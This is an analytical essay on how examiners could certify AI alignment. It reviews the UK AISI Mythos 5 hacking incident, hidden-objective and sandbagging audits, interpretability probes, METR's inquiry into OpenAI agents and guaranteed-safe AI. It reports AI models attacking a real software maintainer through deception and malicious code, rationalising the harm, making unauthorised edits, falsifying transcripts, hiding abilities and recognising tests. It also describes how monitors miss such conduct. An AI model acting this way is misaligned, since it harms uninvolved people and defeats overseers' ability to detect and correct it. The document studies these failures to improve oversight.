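OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that somebody had fabricated its tool results. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other models in fewer than 10%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. Some of that difference may come from the question, which prompts a model to think about purposes. It could also mean that models notice more than they write down.

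Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations of its argument about misalignment, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Examiners can try to make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real deployment. That was in April, and later models may be able to tell the two apart, so examiners would have to repeat the check for each new model.

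### The Mythos 5 case

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on hacking challenges inside simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions. In the worst run, Mythos 5 used malicious code and deception against a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

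The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge seem impossible without breaking the rules, though Mythos 5 misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. It went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate is for this challenge under these conditions, and AISI has said it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

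AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October, and both used replays. When a long task exceeds a model's working memory, software replaces the earlier record with a summary, and the model continues from that summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and removed misleading words such as "persona", which Mythos 5 had used for real people. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. Finally, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI system without internet access invented the responses.

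With all 16 statements included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. By the formula for a clean record, this puts an upper limit of about 11% on how often it would have stopped. When the researchers added a section telling it outright not to attack, it stopped in most replays but still continued in three of 25. In ordinary use, such an order would come from the developer or user and might carry more weight than a line in a summary. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, the model stopped of its own accord in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that its targets were real.

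Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation described in each summary. With about four added statements, it began to answer more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. It gave that answer even more often as more statements were added, but the rate of attacks stayed the same. An examiner who relied on interviews would therefore have greatly overestimated how well the model behaved. Five of the six other models in the comparison showed a similar gap, although for some of them it nearly vanished when the researchers reworded the question.

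AISI concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", in which a model settles on whatever belief lets it finish the task. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, although that was the correct date. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic rated the case about as serious as an earlier incident involving the same model, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

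Because the researchers changed only the information in the summary, the replays are a good test of whether that information affected what Mythos 5 did next. More evidence about real victims made almost no difference. But the replays began when the attack was already under way, so they measured how readily the model stopped and provide little evidence of how often it would start an attack. They also don't show whether the bad reasoning led to the attack or merely excused a plan the model was already following. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but acknowledge they would need detailed information about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

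AISI used the 100 simulated challenges to measure how often models start such attacks. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave in their written reasoning when they held back.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
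| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have clean records on this measure, but neither record is as good as it looks. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it found no way to succeed, so a more capable model with the same aims might have gone ahead. For Opus 5.5, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1% for 300 runs, but those runs were three attempts at each of 100 challenges. If the model tends to do the same thing on every attempt at a given challenge, the evidence is closer to 100 independent trials and the limit is closer to 3%. Opus 5.5 also belongs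 to the generation of models that more often suspect they are being tested for alignment.

Anthropic and AISI interpret the newer models' better results differently. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised the test. Both could be right, but an examiner would have to rule out the second explanation before crediting Opus 5.5 with better aims, so AISI's caution is the better basis for a certificate. Comparing only runs in which the model shows no suspicion would help somewhat, as would using tests the newer models can't recognise or examining what happens inside them.

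Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that examiners take misconduct seriously even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. Models sometimes say this when the situation is real. Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated, and OpenAI found that its models mistook real work for a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A model's claim that it was in a simulation is therefore not a reason to dismiss a bad test result. Good conduct in a test that the model recognises is still only weak evidence of alignment.

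The case also illustrates the problem of related failures that Butler and Finelli identified. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the software that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate. The software would have failed for the same reason as the model, so multiplying their failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of both failing.

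### The undecidability argument

Some people argue that certifying alignment is mathematically impossible, however good the tests are. They rely on Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioral property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it ever sends a forbidden message. For any program P that never sends one, we could write a second program that runs P and sends the forbidden message if and only if P finishes. Checking the second program would then reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

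*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. If alignment is a non-trivial property of how a model's outputs relate to its inputs, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model has it.

The theorem is about arbitrary programs, so it rules out a checker that is always right about every program. It allows a checker that is right about many programs and returns "don't know" for the rest. That is enough for an inspection agency, which can refuse a certificate whenever the result is "don't know". The theorem also allows a proof about one particular program. For example, a program that adds two numbers and stops will clearly never send a forbidden message.

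The theorem may not apply to existing AI models. A language model with fixed limits on the length of its inputs and answers has a finite number of possible inputs, so an examiner could in principle try them all. In practice, testers can only sample, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10^5,000 different inputs of 1,000 tokens. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that can run indefinitely and store unlimited notes, but the number of cases would make exhaustive testing impractical long before undecidability became an obstacle.

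Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture rather than try to establish it afterwards. They argue that a finite set of operations, each proven aligned, can generate infinitely many provably aligned systems. They would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

Proofs about ordinary software are somewhat encouraging. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished proving that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. They could do this because they wrote the program with the proof in mind. But seL4 had only about 9,000 lines of code, and its specification was exact. Nobody has specified as exactly what it means for an AI system's aims to fit what users may rightly ask. Aligned parts also may not always make an aligned whole, since harmless steps can add up to a harmful plan.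 Even a system that is certain to stop may do damage before it stops.

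## What each kind of body needs to see, and what it gets

Tests show only how a system behaves during testing. An examiner who can also look inside the model or read its training records has other ways to search for wrong aims. The developer mostly decides how much of this access to give, because outside examiners usually work under voluntary agreements.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the access levels in this table. The claims in the last column are illustrative.

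| Access level | What the examiner can do | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs to the system and read its outputs | "The system failed in none of 10,000 tests like these." |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | "For every query tested, the chance of this dangerous answer was below 1 in a million." |
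| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model, and retrain it, without being able to copy it | "Retraining the model on a few examples did not bring out a hidden ability." |
| White-box | Do all of this with full access to the weights | The same claims, which a second team can confirm on its own copy |
| Outside-the-box | Read the code, training data, internal test results and details of how customers use the system | "None of the test scenarios appeared in the training data." |

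More access gives an examiner more places to look for hidden aims in a system, but no level of access lets the examiner directly observe that the system has none.

Outside-the-box access, which includes records of how the developer trained a model, is separate from access to the model itself, and an examiner may have either without the other. Training records are useful because they can reveal the causes of a model's behavior. For example, an examiner who finds a training task that rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes knows to test for that behavior, instead of having to guess what to test for.

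Black-box access also makes it hard to tell which part of a system produced a behavior. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused or a separate filter may have blocked its answer, and a block by the filter is not evidence about the model's aims. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

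*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that every audit needs. It argues that querying the actual system produces concrete evidence, and that the system's answers match how it would behave in practice. This is a good reason never to rely on documents alone, but the answers may not match if the system recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

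Developers worry that examiners will leak their weights or trade secrets. De facto white-box access partly addresses this worry because examiners can't take the weights away. Casper and colleagues also suggest secure research rooms and the kind of legal safeguards that auditors in other industries already use. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but later experiments give each side some support.

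### What each verdict needs

| | Field verdict | System verdict | Developer verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does a reliable method of alignment exist? | Is this version aligned in this use? | Does this organisation build and run its systems safely? |
| **Needs to see** | Results that other researchers can repeat, and the failures that nobody published | The exact system in use, its internals, its training records and its real work | Every important system, including unreleased ones, plus computing records, incident logs, security and staff |
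| **Usually gets** | Papers, company reports and models that anyone can download | Answers to queries, some documents and sometimes the model's written reasoning | Whatever the company agrees to show for a limited time |
| **Worst gap** | Companies publish their successes and keep quiet about failures. | The system hides its aims, or the developer submits a different system. | The company leaves something off the list. |

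A literature-review body needs findings that independent researchers can replicate, which is easiest on models whose internals anyone can download and examine. It does not need the weights of any commercial model.

The panel also needs to know about failures. Suppose 20 developers try a new alignment method, it fails for five of them, and those five say nothing. The panel reads 15 reports of success and none of failure. The formula for a clean record, (1 − *p*)^15 = 0.05, then gives an upper bound of about 18% on the failure rate, although the method failed for 25% of the developers who tried it.

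Companies sometimes don't disclose incidents. In late August 2026, two researchers searching the open web found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents had made without authorisation to a German-language site for programmers. According to The Next Web, which cites Reuters, the incident dated from May, and OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks without making it public. A panel that finished its review in mid-August would have missed it, and would have had no power to demand the records even if its members had suspected something.

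When a body is judging a particular system, extra access helps most where the evidence is weakest. In the safety case for Heron 2.1, an invented coding assistant, the least supported claim was that Heron behaves the same way on the job as in tests. An examiner with only black-box access could not obtain any of the evidence proposed for that claim.

### The search for a planted objective

The best-known test of how much access helps is a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

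*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, summarises the design. The hidden objective was to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The experimenters also trained the model not to reveal this objective. The teams could use behavioural tests, analysis of training data, and interpretability tools, which help researchers make sense of a model's internal activity, but not every team had all three. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, did not find it.

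The Google DeepMind researchers conclude from this result that success "relied heavily on access to samples of the training data". Seth and Sankarapu, who want examiners to study the insides of models, cite the same experiment as a success for interpretability tools. Four teams and one model are too few to show exactly how much each kind of access contributed. But in both accounts the losing team lacked the training data, so a regulator who obtained only a model's weights might still miss what the successful teams found.

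The experiment shows that examiners can sometimes find a hidden objective even when a model has learned to conceal it. It can't show how often they would raise a false alarm, because it didn't include a model without a hidden objective. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to repeat the audit in July 2025. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, an agent working alone identified the cause of the model's behaviour 10–13% of the time, and a version that pooled the findings of many investigations did so 42% of the time. These rates are low for an audit meant to provide reassurance, though an agent can try again as often as its owner can afford.

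AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models to have each behaviour, using two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

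The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only a chat interface, and in 58% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI system to write many varied openings, which the model then had to continue as plain text, outside the normal chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues count this as a black-box method because it uses only inputs and outputs. But users can't do this in an ordinary chat window, so an outside examiner might need the developer's help even for this black-box method.

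Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the agent's average success from 40% to 47%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Success fell to 22% with one tool that changed models' internal activity to push them towards honesty. The models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

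The agent was partly to blame for this result, so it supports Google's position less than it seems to. In one case a tool showed the agent internal features that pointed directly to the hidden behaviour, cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might make better use of the same clues. AuditBench also gave the agent no access to training data, so it didn't test the kind of access that the losing team in the earlier experiment lacked.

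No tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points against the models that combined the harder way of teaching the behaviour with the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows whether future frontier models will be more like these or more like the easy ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built on a single kind of training could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

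### False alarms

An agency that issues certificates has to clear good systems as well as catch bad ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could do both. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which differs from hiding an aim but creates a similar difficulty for the examiner. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three harmless ones, which it gave odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team, which didn't know how the first had trained the models, tried to tell which ones were sandbagging.

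After a combined 160 hours of work, the examiners had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they caught the sandbagging model they had missed. They still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than chance.

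Retraining did work well for restoring a sandbagging model's full performance, which took only a single correct example of how to answer a test question. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was a poor way to tell the two kinds apart. But an examiner who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was hiding anything. Permission to retrain may therefore be very useful for a safety case based on what a system can't do, and much less useful for one based on its aims.

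Five models and one team of examiners are too few to give a general error rate. Taylor and colleagues also trained the sandbagging into their models directly, which might make it harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident. They add that their positive result for retraining may not apply to models that sandbag without having been trained to.

### How reliable it is to read a model's internals

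The examiners in the sandbagging game had also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect things like deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while raising a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. These rates would be excellent if deception were common.

Suppose instead that 1 in 10,000 of a system's answers is deceptive. In a million answers, a probe that catches 95% of deception would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. That may be good enough for a monitor if someone can check every alarm, but an inspector can't conclude much from a single alarm.

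A probe can also be less accurate on models that differ from the ones researchers used to build it. In the sandbagging game, a probe correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models across many tasks, which the black-box methods had failed to do. But it also flagged harmless models because of traits such as overusing double negatives. The examiners found the readings hard to interpret and didn't know when to trust them.

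Tools that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary words have had mixed results too. The one that Sheshadri and colleagues included in AuditBench was among the best of the tools that use a model's internals, but it beat plain chat on only 8 of the 14 hidden behaviours. Some researchers have lowered their ambitions. Seth and Sankarapu describe a shift at Google DeepMind from trying to reverse-engineer models towards more practical work, though they name Anthropic as an exception. They also cite studies in which sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking internal activity into recognisable concepts, did worse than simple probes on practical tasks.

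For now, internal evidence can strengthen a verdict on a system or give an examiner a reason to look further. It isn't dependable enough to justify certifying a system mainly on the grounds that a probe found no problem.

### The audit gap

Laws and standards often depend on examiners being able to check more than they can. Seth and Sankarapu call this the "audit gap", the difference between the access that a rule's claims presuppose and the access that independent examiners can get. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but doesn't specify how to establish that an interpretation is correct.

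They ranked access on a scale from behaviour alone, through documents, partial internals and full internals, to the powers of a state. They then coded 21 laws, standards and other frameworks by colour. Green means independent examiners can routinely check what the rule demands. Amber means they can check part of it, or could under special arrangements. Red means checking would take access that examiners don't generally have.

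In their full table, 16 of the 21 are amber, three are red, and one, a UN resolution, has no rating. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, has the best rating, between green and amber. Tests can support most of its claims, such as that a system is robust to specified inputs. One of the red entries is California's SB-53, which makes developers of frontier models publish assessments of catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a developer can comply even if no outsider can verify the assessment. The other two are a group of articles in the EU's AI Act and SB-1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

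The coding is too rough to use as a measurement:

- Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text, and used secondary sources and official summaries for the rest.
- They judged what examiners can get from voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, and left out one-off arrangements. METR's 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, for which four companies shared their internal models' raw reasoning, came too late to count.
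- Their formal definition compares examiners' access with the evidence that a rule accepts. Eight of the amber entries accept behavioural evidence alone, which examiners already have, so under that definition they should be green. The colours seem to follow what each rule claims instead.
- The text mentions four red entries and the table shows three. The fourth appears to be SB-1047, counted twice.

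These problems don't affect the main conclusion, because it doesn't depend on the count. If no examiner can establish that a system has no hidden aims, nobody can check compliance with a rule requiring developers to show this, whatever colour the rule is given.

Seth and Sankarapu propose to narrow the gap with a voluntary trial. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help with bioweapons. It would support the claim with a probe, an experiment that disables the parts of the model thought to be responsible, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An examiner would repeat all three inside a secure computing environment and publish the result whether or not it supported the claim. Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler parts are feasible today on models with up to about 70 billion parameters, but not yet on the largest ones.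 They acknowledge that the trial might replace one weak form of assurance with another, and the sandbagging game suggests that this concern is justified.

### Two inquiries into one incident

Two outside bodies with very different access studied the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One was a small team from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. The other was the UN's scientific panel on AI.

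*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms in detail. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

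OpenAI chose the dates the team could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The team could not investigate whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. According to The Decoder, METR had recently published its own list of questions that such an investigation should answer, including what safeguards were active.

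OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, so the team couldn't run replays like those the UK AI Security Institute ran with Mythos 5. The team could study what the agents had written but couldn't test explanations for it.

Their experience also shows how much depends on who selects the evidence. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader one. The team then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen agent messages to transcripts, and estimated from this that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main channel. The records still weren't entirely trustworthy, because agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts.

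The 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, were too much for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using an estimated $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors they were slow to notice and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports their warning that relying on the model could weaken the investigation.

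The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, less than a month after METR's report. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. It covers events from May to July, a longer period than METR could examine. It also explains how training can produce misaligned goals, which was outside METR's scope, and concludes that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal what they do. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It warns that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

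METR's team could therefore say specifically what the agents did and how they reasoned, but could explain little about why OpenAI's training had produced such agents. The panel could place the incident in a general account of how AI systems go wrong, but it had no inspectors to check what the companies said, and confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was also outside METR's scope. For events before and after the period METR covered, the panel had to rely mainly on the companies' word.

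The brief would have been much weaker without METR's report, because it would have relied mainly on the companies for evidence of what their own systems did. The panel can't compel anyone to supply such evidence. It also notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is a good reason for inspectors to share their findings with a panel.

Neither inquiry produced a certificate or a judgement on whether alignment is solved. One misaligned system is enough to refute a claim that every system is aligned, so METR had ample access to test that claim. To find that OpenAI's current systems are aligned, METR would have needed most of what its access terms excluded.

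### The dispute over the terms

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. Critics objected that an inquiry isn't independent if the company under investigation supplies the tools, can edit the result and decides whether the investigators may return. They also thought the team was too small and the questions were too narrow. Some wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

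In METR's report, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their substantive conclusions, praise OpenAI for sharing more data when asked, and think the exercise sets a strong precedent. The report also states at the start that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those noted in the text.

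That statement makes the redactions less worrying than the review's limited scope. Readers can see roughly where METR had to leave something out, but they can't know what it would have found in the months it wasn't allowed to examine. The unauthorised edits to the German site dated from May, and outsiders found them only within days of METR's publication, either before or after.

The terms were still better than those of METR's earlier review of OpenAI's safety experiments on an open-weight model, when a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public post to OpenAI for approval (METR, 2025). The inquiry also seems to have revealed more than the company did on its own. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complains that OpenAI's technical report mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the most important questions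 unanswered, and finds METR's report far more revealing. METR and Redwood staff also spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

METR's worry about discouraging companies is reasonable as long as companies can refuse to let investigators in. A law requiring them to admit investigators after a serious incident would largely remove that worry. Companies might then write less down, so the law would also have to require them to keep the transcripts.

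## Whether one verdict can stand in for the other

Even an examiner with excellent access will sometimes pass a misaligned system. How much we should trust a pass depends on how often that happens and how likely the system was to be aligned before anyone inspected it.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer's method aligns a share *r* of the systems it produces, and an examiner inspects one of them. Let *d* be the chance that the inspection catches a misaligned system, and *f* the chance that it fails an aligned one. Of all the systems the method produces, a share *r*(1 − *f*) are aligned and pass, and a share (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*) are misaligned and pass anyway. So the probability that a system which passed is aligned is:

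*r*(1 − *f*) / [*r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)]

If *r* = 0.9, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, then out of 1,000 systems, 900 are aligned, and 810 of those pass. The other 100 are misaligned, and 10 of those pass. So 810 of the 820 systems that pass are aligned, or about 99%. The table gives this probability for other values of *r* and *d*, with *f* still at 0.1.

| Share of systems the method aligns (*r*) | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.1 |
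|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

In the last column, the inspection fails aligned and misaligned systems equally often, so a pass is no evidence that a system is aligned. In the bottom row, a system that passes even a very good inspection has only an even chance of being aligned, because misaligned systems are so common that as many of them pass as aligned ones, even though the inspection catches most of them.

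A good method can partly make up for a poor inspection, and a good inspection can partly make up for a poor method. A method that aligns 99% of systems, followed by a useless inspection, gives the same 0.99 as a method that aligns 90%, followed by an inspection that catches 90% of the failures. But either can fully replace the other only if it is perfect. If *r* were 1, an inspector would have nothing to find. If *d* were 1, no misaligned system could pass, and the inspector could ignore how the developer made the system.

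The examiner can't learn *r* or *d* from the system under examination, because *r* describes how a method performs across many systems and *d* describes how an inspection performs on systems whose faults are already known. An inspection agency can't get *d* from its own records either, because a misaligned system that passed inspection looks like a success until it does some harm. Measuring *d* takes alignment science, specifically research that tests the inspection on systems with planted faults.

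Guessing these numbers is risky. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the examiners cleared only one of the five models, and it was one of the two that were hiding an ability. Five models are too few to establish a rate, but anyone who had assumed the inspection was roughly 90% accurate would have been badly misled.

The formula also assumes a single attempt. With *r*, *d* and *f* at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, half of the systems that fail are in fact aligned, so developers can reasonably ask for a second try. Suppose an inspection catches half of misaligned systems, and a developer may submit the same system five times. If the results are independent, a misaligned system has a 97% chance of passing at least once. A pass then leaves the probability of alignment at about 0.90, the same as before the inspection. A certificate should therefore state how many times the system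 failed before it passed.

It is harder to establish that every system that matters is aligned than that a particular one is. If there are 50 such systems, each independently 99% likely to be aligned, the chance that all of them are is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. To be 99% sure that all 50 are aligned, examiners would need to be about 99.98% sure of each.

Systems built with the same method probably aren't independent. In the extreme case, where either all 50 are aligned or all 50 are misaligned, the chance that all are aligned goes back up to 99%. But in the other 1% of cases, all 50 are misaligned, and some of them may be monitoring the others.

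### Systems that are safe by construction

Some researchers hope to make a field verdict do most of the work by finding a way to build systems that come with a mathematical guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches with three parts:

- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.
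- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't, assuming that the world model is right.

The history of bridges offers a comparison. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. The failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, mostly because engineers developed a better theory of bridges in general, and only partly because they examined each bridge more closely.

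One attraction of computer-checked proofs is that people don't have to understand the AI system, or even the proof. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof of any length. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues saw the specialised labour of writing such proofs as a serious burden and hoped that AI would take it over. AI systems have since become much better at this, so writing the proofs is probably no longer the hardest part.

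It is harder to be sure that the proof is about the right thing. In their example, an AI system translates programs from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to have none of the security holes on a stated list. The world model only has to cover which inputs the program may get and what an attacker can do. The specification and the world model are both short enough for people to check.

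Guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much more difficult. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and their circumstances, so the world model would have to be enormous. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs. Or the developer could use a measurable proxy for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it (Goodhart's law).

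The world model also has to be right. Suppose the probability that it is wrong is at most *ε* at each step the system takes. A proof then supports a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n* that the system stays within the specification for *n* steps. If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, that is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. So even a flawless proof could guarantee very little about an agent that works for months.

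Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where less is known. Where people are too complicated to predict, the model can list everything they might do, and the system must then be safe in every case. They also point out that an AI system could carry out a complicated plan to seize power only if the world were fairly predictable, in which case people could build a good model of it too. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

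That last reply is correct, and stating the assumptions is an advantage over a safety case that leaves them unstated. But a stated assumption can still be false, so someone has to check that it holds where the system will be used. The predictability argument seems weaker to me than the others if the system is better at prediction than the people who write the model.

With a guarantee of this kind, examiners would spend less time testing the system and more time auditing the specification and the model. They would also have to check the machine itself, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. This approach could be very worthwhile for narrow products. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, for example, but nobody has a comparable specification for a general assistant.

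The guarantee also concerns a system's effects rather than its aims, so it isn't quite a verdict on alignment. For the same reason, it holds however the developer trained the system and even if nobody can interpret it. A system that wanted to do harm could qualify if the verifier showed that it never would. Most people would be happy with that as long as the proof's assumptions held, but they would have good reason to worry about what the system might do if those assumptions failed.

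### Handing the work to a trusted system

Conversely, a verdict on one AI system might stand in for a verdict on the whole field. If examiners could establish that one very capable system was trustworthy, people might not need a general method of alignment, because that system could align its successors.

Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem allows for this. In his account, a safe superintelligence would either help design the next generation or tell people that it couldn't make that generation safe. If it tried its hardest and failed, Carlsmith argues, humans working alone would not have done better. The system would need to be in what he and others call a "basin of corrigibility", though it wouldn't need perfect values. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown. One that is corrigible enough would also want its successors to be corrigible, so small faults would shrink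 from one generation to the next.

The first trusted system doesn't have to be a superintelligence. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sets a nearer target, an AI system that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Following the researcher Jan Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP", for "minimum viable product". His case for aiming at it goes roughly like this:

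1. Building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could do the second unaided, they could do the first.
2. With the first in hand, they could reach the second much faster, because AI researchers are quick and easy to copy.
3. People may be able to manage only the first by themselves. Then this is the only one of the two routes that works.

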